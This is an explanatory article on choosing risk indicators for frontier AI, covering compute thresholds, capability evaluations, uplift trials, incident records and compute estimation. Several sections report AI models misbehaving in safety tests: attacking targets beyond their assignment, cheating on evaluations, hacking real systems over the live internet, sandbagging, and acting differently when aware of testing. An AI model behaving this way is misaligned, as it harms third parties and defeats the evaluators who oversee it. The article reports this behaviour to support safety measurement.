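# Choosing risk indicators for frontier AI systems: training compute and its alternatives

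## What a risk indicator is for

A risk indicator for artificial intelligence is a measurable quantity that regulators and developers use to estimate which AI models could do serious harm. They use these indicators mainly for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most laws that single out such models use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Other candidates include scores on capability tests, a model's release date, its number of users and the size of the company behind it.

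Regulators need a risk indicator because they can't thoroughly test every model. Finding out whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen or break into a power grid takes specialists, deep access to the model and a lot of time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, reports that in 2017 only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute, and that more than 200 had by the time the article appeared. Few of those models warrant thorough testing, and regulators want an easy measurement that identifies them.

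### Hazard, risk and the terms around them

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, M, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and M can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. This potential for serious harm is M's hazard, and it does not depend on how the company deploys M or who can use it. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, taking into account deployment, safeguards and exposure as well. The risk is low if the company keeps M on its own servers for forty vetted vaccine researchers, and higher if it publishes M's weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download.

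*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also defines risk as the combination of likelihood and severity of harm. It notes that risk depends partly on factors outside the model, such as how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, how much the relevant capabilities raise real-world risk remains very uncertain, because producing such weapons involves practical barriers that a model does not remove.

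M's training compute, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is an indicator because it is measurable and helps in estimating the hazard. An indicator is a proxy if it moves with the hazard without necessarily causing it. Release date is clearly a proxy, since newer models tend to be more capable, but releasing an unchanged M six months later would not make it more dangerous. A causal driver is a factor whose change would itself change the hazard. If the company removes virology papers from the training data and the retrained model can no longer help with the pathogen, then the data were a driver. Compute is harder to classify, and doing so requires proper tests of causation. A threshold is a value of the indicator at which a duty or limit begins, such as a duty on M's developer to notify an authority once training passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

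A proxy may be adequate for choosing which models to test, but it becomes unreliable when developers can change its value without changing the hazard.

### The chain from compute to harm

Compute, data and algorithms together produce capability, which is what M is able to do. Capability and behaviour produce hazard. Behaviour is what M tends to do with its abilities, such as whether it refuses the request for pathogen instructions or deceives its users. Deployment, safeguards and exposure then turn hazard into risk. A refusal the company trained into M is part of its behaviour, whereas a filter that screens M's answers on the company's servers is a safeguard, which does not carry over if somebody copies the weights.

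Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a similar sequence as a string of correlations. Training compute correlates with loss (the size of the model's prediction errors), loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. Since all of these correlations are imperfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. A little arithmetic shows how quickly accuracy drains away. In the simplest case, where every link is linear and each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply. Three links of 0.8 each, which would be respectable taken singly, give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51 from end to end. (The 0.8 is invented; nobody has measured all three links.)

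An indicator further along the chain should therefore track risk better, but it also tends to become available later and cost more. The table shows where the main candidates fall on the chain and gives Heim and Koessler's ratings of them.

| Indicator | Place on the chain | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Available before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training algorithm | Input to capability | Low | Low | Yes |
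| Number of parameters | Input to capability | Low to medium | High | Yes |
| Amount and quality of data | Input to capability | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Training compute | Input to capability | Medium | High | Yes |
| Effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) | Between inputs and capability | Medium to high | Medium | No |
| Loss | Between inputs and capability | Medium to high | Medium to high | No |
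| Capability evaluations | Capability | Medium to high | Medium | No |
| Number of users | Deployment and exposure | High for some risks, low for others | High | No |
| Applications | Deployment and exposure | High for some risks, low for others | Medium | Sometimes |
| Risk estimates | Risk | High | Low | Yes |
| Recorded harm | End of the chain | High | Low | No |

Two researchers made these judgements, which they describe as preliminary, and some are debatable. For example, they rate capability evaluations as moderately easy to measure in the table, but call measuring capabilities "very challenging" in the accompanying text. Still, it is clear enough that no indicator scores high on both correlation with risk and ease of measurement, except the number of users, which does so only for certain risks and can be measured only after people have started using the model.

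The ratings leave out release date and developer size. Release date is outside the chain but partly reflects compute budgets, data and algorithms, which all change over time. Developer size comes at the start of the chain, because money buys compute. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a "large frontier developer" under the state's law as a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. This revenue test applies in addition to a compute criterion. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the expert group that had advised the state's governor was wary of relying on thresholds based on a company's properties, which might miss key players, and thought training compute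 might be the "most attractive option". A size threshold could miss a small firm with a very capable model, for example.

### Scaling laws and the proposals of 2023

Compute owes its position to scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have found between the resources that go into training and the loss of the resulting model. As compute grows, with parameters and data growing in step, loss falls along a smooth curve. A common form is

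L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would leave 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89 of the loss above the floor, wherever on the curve the developer started. This regularity lets a developer train several small models, fit the curve and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it.

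It is harder to forecast what the large model can do. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored near zero on an arithmetic benchmark until performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers consider such jumps an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) are not persuaded, because all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a car crashes, are often the ones that matter, and nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would have predicted the jump. The company could therefore use M's compute budget to estimate roughly how well M would predict text, but would learn much less about whether M would be any good at virology.

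The same white paper, with 24 contributors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, shows why compute nevertheless became the first choice. Developers need to know before they start whether a rule on development applies to them, and no rigorous method existed for predicting whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. Developers could tell from the training plan how much compute a model would use, and compute correlated with the breadth and depth of capabilities. It was also so expensive that anyone above the threshold could probably afford to comply. The paper therefore suggested, without firmly recommending it, a rule that would treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP", as having the potential for dangerous capabilities. It estimated that this much compute would cost close to $100 million or more. A US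 executive order of October 2023 (since revoked) used the same figure for reporting duties, and the EU's AI Act adopted 10²⁵. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds practical reasons for the choice: compute is detectable, governments can deny it to people, and it comes from a concentrated chip industry.

Anderljung and colleagues themselves recognized two of the main weaknesses of compute thresholds. Algorithms improve every year, so the same amount of compute produces more capability, and they suggested that a formula could lower the threshold over time. Someone could also take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further. Sara Hooker, one of the 24 contributors, later became the best-known critic of the approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to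 mitigate risk", since the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Developers now also make trained models more capable at run time, by having them reason for longer or sample many answers, and by building them into agents with tools and memory. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10²⁴ in one that compensates at run time, though these figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected that enhancements after pre-training would not let models skip several generations of scaling. Ansari would still keep compute thresholds as a pre-screen, as would Heim and Koessler. They disagree about how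 many hazardous models fall below the threshold and how fast that number is growing.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues give each kind of threshold a different function. A compute threshold is an initial filter. M's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, so the authority looks at M and the company takes precautions such as securing the weights. A capability threshold is the main trigger for further safety measures. If testers find that M can guide a novice through the pathogen work, the company must add safeguards or hold M back. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example how much M's release may raise the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

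Risk thresholds are the most principled of these, and other industries use them routinely. The US aviation regulator wants failures that would prevent continued safe flight to be no more likely than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and below 1 in a million it is broadly acceptable. For AI, there is little of the historical data used to set such figures, and things can go wrong in far more ways. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for any decision.

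They propose an indirect approach, in which a company or regulator first sets a tolerable level of risk. It then models the pathways from a capability to a harm to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed that limit. This level becomes the capability threshold used for day-to-day decisions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes capability thresholds as closest to what is needed, because they avoid the compounding uncertainty of likelihood estimates. However, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

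### Selecting, releasing and capping

How good an indicator has to be depends on the decision it is used for. Suppose five of 200 models are hazardous, and a compute threshold selects 20 models, including four of the hazardous ones. This is a decent result for choosing which models to examine, because evaluators test 20 models instead of 200, although sixteen of those tests are unnecessary and one hazardous model is missed. If the same threshold decided which models could be released, it would permanently block sixteen harmless models and allow the release of a hazardous one. Heim and Koessler argue that, in general, cruder proxies should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. A decision on release can wait for better evidence, since by then the model exists and people can test it.

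A cap on development has to apply before training ends, when there is no finished model to evaluate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on pausing AI development, bases the cap on compute and rejects evaluations as the primary threshold, arguing that they cannot account for every potential risk. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists related proposals, including permits before high-compute training and a ceiling above which nobody may train, with exceptions for bodies such as a multinational safety consortium. Koessler and colleagues oppose using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The case for a compute cap depends largely on how dangerous a model can be before anyone has tested it. If thieves could take M's weights halfway through training, or if M could escape its developers' control, a crude early limit could prevent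 harm that a more precise test would come too late to prevent. If the danger starts with release, the cap mostly stops harmless work.

### What makes a good indicator

The literature broadly agrees on the qualities to look for:

- It tracks the hazard, so that models above the line really are more dangerous than models below it.
- It is available early, ideally from the training plan.
- An outside party can verify it.
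- Developers cannot easily game it, in the sense of lowering the number without lowering the hazard.
- It is cheap to obtain.

Heim and Koessler also want an indicator to rise with the developer's spending, so that the burden falls on firms that can bear it. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that a definition should be clear and flexible.

Compute does well on every quality except the first, tracking the hazard closely. Cloud providers already bill by chip-hours, so a third party can check a compute figure without seeing the model's design, and a developer who cuts compute while using the same algorithms gets a weaker model. Capability evaluations track the hazard more closely but do worse on most of the other qualities. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the result, and failing to find a capability doesn't prove the model lacks it. A developer can also choose tests that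 make its model look safe, or a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

Specialised models are the clearest cases in which training compute fails to track hazard. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. Tools of this kind need little compute. ESM3, a biology model, was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the model still has high-impact capabilities, because it helps with certain stages of making a biological weapon, and that the European Commission could designate it individually. The Commission has not adopted this argument. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow models out of their definition because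 more targeted rules would suit them better. Missing a tool like MegaSyn therefore counts against compute only if the threshold was meant to catch such tools.

Flexibility matters because none of these qualities is permanent. In its comments on California's draft report, LawAI accepted that some threshold is necessary and that any threshold will become obsolete. The cause could be better algorithms, more computation at run time, or distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a stronger one. LawAI therefore wanted lawmakers to make quick, regular updates a core part of the design.

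## Deciding which hazard the indicator should predict

Checking an indicator's accuracy requires a measured outcome to compare it with. In the earlier example of five hazardous models among 200, we assumed that the five were known. No such list exists, so researchers substitute something they can observe, such as a model's score on a hacking test or the number of incidents involving it.

Whether an indicator ranks two models correctly can depend on which hazard it is meant to predict. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Astra completed attacks on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*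 (2026) reports that in the company's own simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If release date were the indicator, with newer models assumed to be more hazardous, it would rank this pair correctly by AISI's measure but wrongly by OpenAI's.

The type of harm also matters. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four types that developers must always assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that each type needs its own tests, because a model with unremarkable general capability scores may still be able to help with a cyberattack. He describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature and manipulation testing as in its early stages. Much of the evidence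 about indicators will therefore concern hacking and may not apply to the other harms.

Four kinds of outcome are available.

| Outcome | What it measures | What it mostly misses | Models with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | What a model can do in a test | Active defenders, practical obstacles, human partners | Nine on AISI's 32-step network in April 2026; three on its hardened network in December |
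| Trial of human uplift | How much access to AI improves people's performance | Experts, newer models | One comparison per trial, seldom a score per model |
| Test of unauthorised behaviour | How often a model oversteps its instructions | Behaviour outside tests, new kinds of failure | Three in AISI's September 2026 comparison |
| Real incidents | Harm, or near-harm, that happened | Unreported cases, differences in use | A handful, mostly without usage figures |

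### Dangerous-capability evaluations

AISI tests hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take humans an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. According to AISI results quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version of Mythos Preview tested in May finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

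Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). The April and May versions had 3 and 6 successes, but if both had a true success rate of 45%, a difference of at least three would still occur about a quarter of the time. The average number of steps completed is more useful for comparing models, because eight of the nine models in the April comparison never finished and would all have a success rate of zero. Steps differ in difficulty, though, so an average of 22 steps doesn't amount to 37% more hazard than an average of 16.

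Differences in test conditions can also create a false trend. AISI gave the newer models up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, but gave two older ones, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, only up to 10 million. Models kept making progress as their budgets grew, so comparing their best scores by release date would wrongly attribute some of the improvement from larger budgets to the newer models themselves. AISI avoids this by plotting steps against tokens, which allows a comparison of all nine models at 10 million. In a later post, AISI reports that raising the token limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

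The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access. Failures also need careful interpretation. In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the office-computing part, so the result is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

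By December 2026 AISI had a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to a takeover. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The solve rate separates Sol from the two Astra models, but it is 100% for both of those, so it can't be used to test whether an indicator ranks them correctly. Their costs do differ. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of $168 per solve for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

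The same article lists many caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding to the attack, and a configuration error let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. These caveats matter a lot for estimating real-world danger but less for ranking models, provided every model had the same advantages.

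A test on real products leaves more room to measure improvement in later models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, in which the security company gives models objectives to achieve on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra did better than Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

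Few models have results on any of these tests. With nine models, an observed correlation of 0.7 between an indicator and the range score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.93, so the indicator could be nearly useless or excellent. The true uncertainty is larger, because Anthropic and OpenAI made all nine, and models from the same company share data and methods.

### Trials of human uplift

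A cyber range tests a model working alone. In biology, the main concern is what a person could do with a model's help, and much of the work is manual. Researchers can measure this directly with a human uplift trial, in which they randomly assign participants to work with or without AI and compare how well the two groups do.

Hong and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026, with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a decrease of about 9 percentage points to an increase of 6. The results show no sign that AI helped people complete the sequence, but they don't rule out that it nearly doubled the completion rate. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people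 in each group, four times as many as took part.

By contrast, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that, in AISI's testing, AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. Both accounts could be true, because help with individual steps may have little visible effect on how many people finish the whole sequence. Suppose a procedure has five steps and a novice has a 60% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 65%, the chance of finishing rises only to about 12%, a difference that a study of 153 participants would probably not detect. Knowledge tests are weaker evidence here because they leave out the manual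 work.

Uplift trials come closer to measuring the harm than any test of a model alone, but they are slow, and newer models are out by the time results appear. A trial of novices is also weak evidence of how much a trained biologist could gain. The more basic problem for choosing among indicators is that a two-group trial yields only one comparison, while relating uplift to training compute would take a separate group for each of many models. At 320 people per group, ten models and a control group would need 3,520 participants. Regulators would do better to compare indicators using cheaper evaluations, with an occasional trial to check whether those evaluations correspond to real help.

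### Tests of unauthorised behaviour

A model may also do harm that nobody asked for. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test for this before Astra's release. AISI asked models to complete a hacking evaluation and recorded whether they also attacked targets outside it, especially by tampering with software that other people rely on. A language model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt.

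The result was the 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. An older model, GPT-5.5, never completed an attack, though Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* notes that AISI ran it through a smaller set of tests. These are rates of completed attacks, and completing one takes both a tendency to attack and the skill to finish:

rate of completed attacks = rate of attempts × success rate per attempt

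If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, their hypothetical completion rates would be 29% and 6%. An indicator of misbehaviour rather than skill should therefore count attempts as well as completed attacks.

The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. When AISI told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, completed attacks fell substantially, though not to zero. The 29.2% figure therefore applies to Astra under one set of instructions.

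OpenAI's contrary result came from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI comparison, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The company was grading its own product at launch, but the difference between the tests could be enough to explain the disagreement. The Codex simulation covered ordinary programming work, whereas AISI built scenarios around the kind of failure that had already caused incidents. Astra may well behave better than Sol in most situations and worse in a small class of dangerous ones. AISI's test is more relevant for a regulator concerned with severe harm, though AISI acknowledges that scenarios drawn from past incidents can't reveal kinds of failure that no earlier model has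 shown.

Milder misbehaviour is more common and easier to count. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat in at least some of its cyber evaluations, where cheating meant taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Nobody has established that a model's cheating rate predicts its rate of serious attacks.

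All these tests share a weakness, which is that a model may notice it is in a test and behave differently. AISI calls this the main limitation of its September results, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. This does more damage than ordinary noise. Random error in an outcome shrinks a correlation in a predictable way:

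observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. With a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as about 0.62, and more runs would bring the measured correlation closer to 0.8. But if newer models recognise tests more often and behave better when they do, measured misbehaviour can fall with release date while real misbehaviour stays the same or rises. More runs would make that measurement more precise without correcting the bias.

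### Real incidents

Incidents involve harm that actually happened, or nearly did, and so avoid the artificiality of tests. However, the number of recorded incidents depends on more than the model:

recorded incidents = incidents per unit of use × amount of use × share reported

If two models are equally hazardous, but people use one ten times as much and are twice as likely to report its incidents, it will have twenty times as many recorded incidents. An indicator that predicts this count may therefore be predicting only how popular a model is.

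Reports of AI hazards follow press coverage. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards whose entries draw on press articles. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers the launch of GPT-6 Astra. A second entry, OECD's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), followed four days later and covers both the model's hacking ability and complaints that it had not sufficiently cited earlier mathematical research. A less famous model with the same abilities would probably have had neither entry.

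It is also unclear what to count. In July 2026 AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors". One could count the whole challenge as one incident, or count the 10 runs or the 19 actions separately. We also can't conclude that Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model without knowing how many runs each model had, because 17 actions in 85 runs would be the same rate as two in 10.

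The testers' choices also contributed. OpenAI points out that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, which AISI considers a possible cause. Axios describes a separate case in which the testing company Irregular mistakenly gave OpenAI models internet access, and the models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems after a configuration error left a test environment connected to the internet. These cases show that models can do real damage when containment fails. But the number of incidents per model mostly reflects how many hacking tests it undergoes, how carefully testers run them, and whether anyone discloses the incidents.

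Incidents are still useful for deciding what to test. AISI designed its September comparison in response to the July cases and could then test several models in similar situations under controlled conditions, which isn't possible with incident records.

### Equal compute, unequal risk

AISI tested Astra with its classifiers off, while OpenAI released it with safeguards designed to block the same behaviour. Turning a filter on or off can greatly change the likelihood of harm without changing a model's training compute or release date. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 seem to be one model released commercially with two levels of safeguards. If so, they have the same training compute and release date, and neither indicator could predict any difference in risk between them.

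An indicator drawn from training should therefore have to predict hazard, measured with the safeguards off. Testing some models with safeguards on and others with them off would mix hazard with risk and make a good indicator look poor. Estimating risk requires a separate measurement of how well the safeguards hold. The UK government's summary reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but that every system they tested remained vulnerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine the measurements. A developer pairs each risk indicator with a control indicator, and when the risk indicator reaches a set level, the safeguards have to reach a matching level on the control indicator.

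### A procedure for choosing the outcome

Regulators can settle the outcome in four steps, here with an attack on a company network as the example.

1. Name the harm, including who would cause it and to whom. "Serious cyber risk" is too vague to test, whereas "a person with no hacking experience uses the model to take over a small company's network" is not. Vagueness is common: Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety frameworks, and all twelve got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because words like "severe" came without measurable conditions.

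2. Choose the outcome closest to that harm for which enough models have data. The average number of steps on a cyber range would do, as long as current models don't all score zero or full marks. Since the harm involves a novice and the range tests the model alone, a small uplift trial should check that higher range scores mean more help for novices.

3. Fix the test conditions before testing and keep them the same for every model. This covers the token budget, tools, instructions, starting access, defenders and safeguards. If testers later raise the budget, they should rerun the older models or compare all of them at the old budget.

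4. Record the uncertainty next to the score. An entry for Mythos Preview in April would read "3 of 10 runs, 95% interval 7% to 65%, up to 100 million tokens, no active defenders". Testers should also note any likely bias and its direction, for example that awareness of being in a test probably lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour. With results for only nine models, they should not declare an indicator that correlates at 0.7 with the outcome better than one at 0.5.

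## Measuring training compute

Once a regulator has chosen an outcome, it can consider the indicators that might predict it, starting with training compute, which is already used in law. Developers and outside analysts have to estimate training compute, and they first have to agree on which operations to count.

### Two ways to estimate it

One method starts from the model. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, gives the usual approximation for large language models:

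C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. In the forward pass the model predicts the next token, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. In the backward pass the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, at about twice the cost, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

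Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient historical example because Meta published the inputs. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) rounds the data to 15 trillion tokens and the compute to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The difference doesn't matter in practice because both compute figures are well over the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

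The approximation works for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so P should be the number used per token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, setting P to a trillion would overstate its compute twentyfold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

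Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. The Commission gives the example of an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. With a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the training compute is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5, or about 10²³ FLOP.

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, Llama's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 27 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips running for 70 days. An analyst who knew the type and number of chips and how long they ran, but assumed 50% utilisation, would overestimate the total by a quarter.

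Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as model size, so a smaller model can use more compute than a larger one. One of the small models in the Commission's guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters, was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens and used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.7 times as much.

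### How far off the estimates are

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared 23 pairs of model-based and hardware-based estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the model-based estimate were 9 × 10²⁴ and the hardware-based one 1.26 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean would be about 1.06 × 10²⁵, slightly above the EU threshold.

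The Commission did not adopt this. Developers may use any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and they must document their assumptions. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP and still be within the margin.

Heim and Koessler argue that, despite this kind of imprecision, the exact details of the method are not critical because the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is mostly right. If models' compute were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over the two orders of magnitude around a threshold, an error of a factor of 1.4 could change the classification of only about 15% of them.

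The factor of 1.4 measures only the disagreement between methods. Both can be wrong together, for example if a developer leaves the same stage of training out of each. Outsiders face larger errors, which depend on how much the developer has disclosed. For an open model like Llama, they can multiply the published parameter and token counts themselves. If an analyst has to guess both numbers, and each guess is typically off by a factor of 2, the compute estimate will typically be off by a factor of about 2.7, assuming the errors are independent. If both guesses are off by 2 in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of 4. With a typical error, an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ could correspond to a true value anywhere from about 7 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵, so it can't settle whether the model is above 10²⁵.

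This is normal for closed models. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. For leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders have no published parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours to put into either formula. Regulators can demand the figures, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that existing regimes rely on developers' own reports, without an independent check.

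### What counts as training

Training used to consist almost entirely of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large data set. A 2025 article that Epoch AI, a research institute, published jointly with writers from Google DeepMind puts pre-training at 90–99% of the total when legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act. Developers now spend compute on several other activities that make a model more capable:

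- Post-training refines the pre-trained model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training software reinforces whatever earned a high score.
- Synthetic data is training material that another model, or an earlier version of the same one, has generated.
- Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher".
- Reward models are separate models that score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning.

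Under recital 111 of the AI Act, cumulative training compute includes compute used for activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

The 2023 US executive order was much less specific. Epoch AI describes the order's method as adding pre-training and post-training compute together, while *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the order did not specify how to treat fine-tuning. The US column of the table follows Epoch AI's reading.

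| Computation | European Commission | US order (revoked) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Developer's own post-training | Counts | Counts, though the order did not spell this out |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Need not count | Does not count |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Need not count | Does not count |
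| Training a reward model | Need not count | Does not count |

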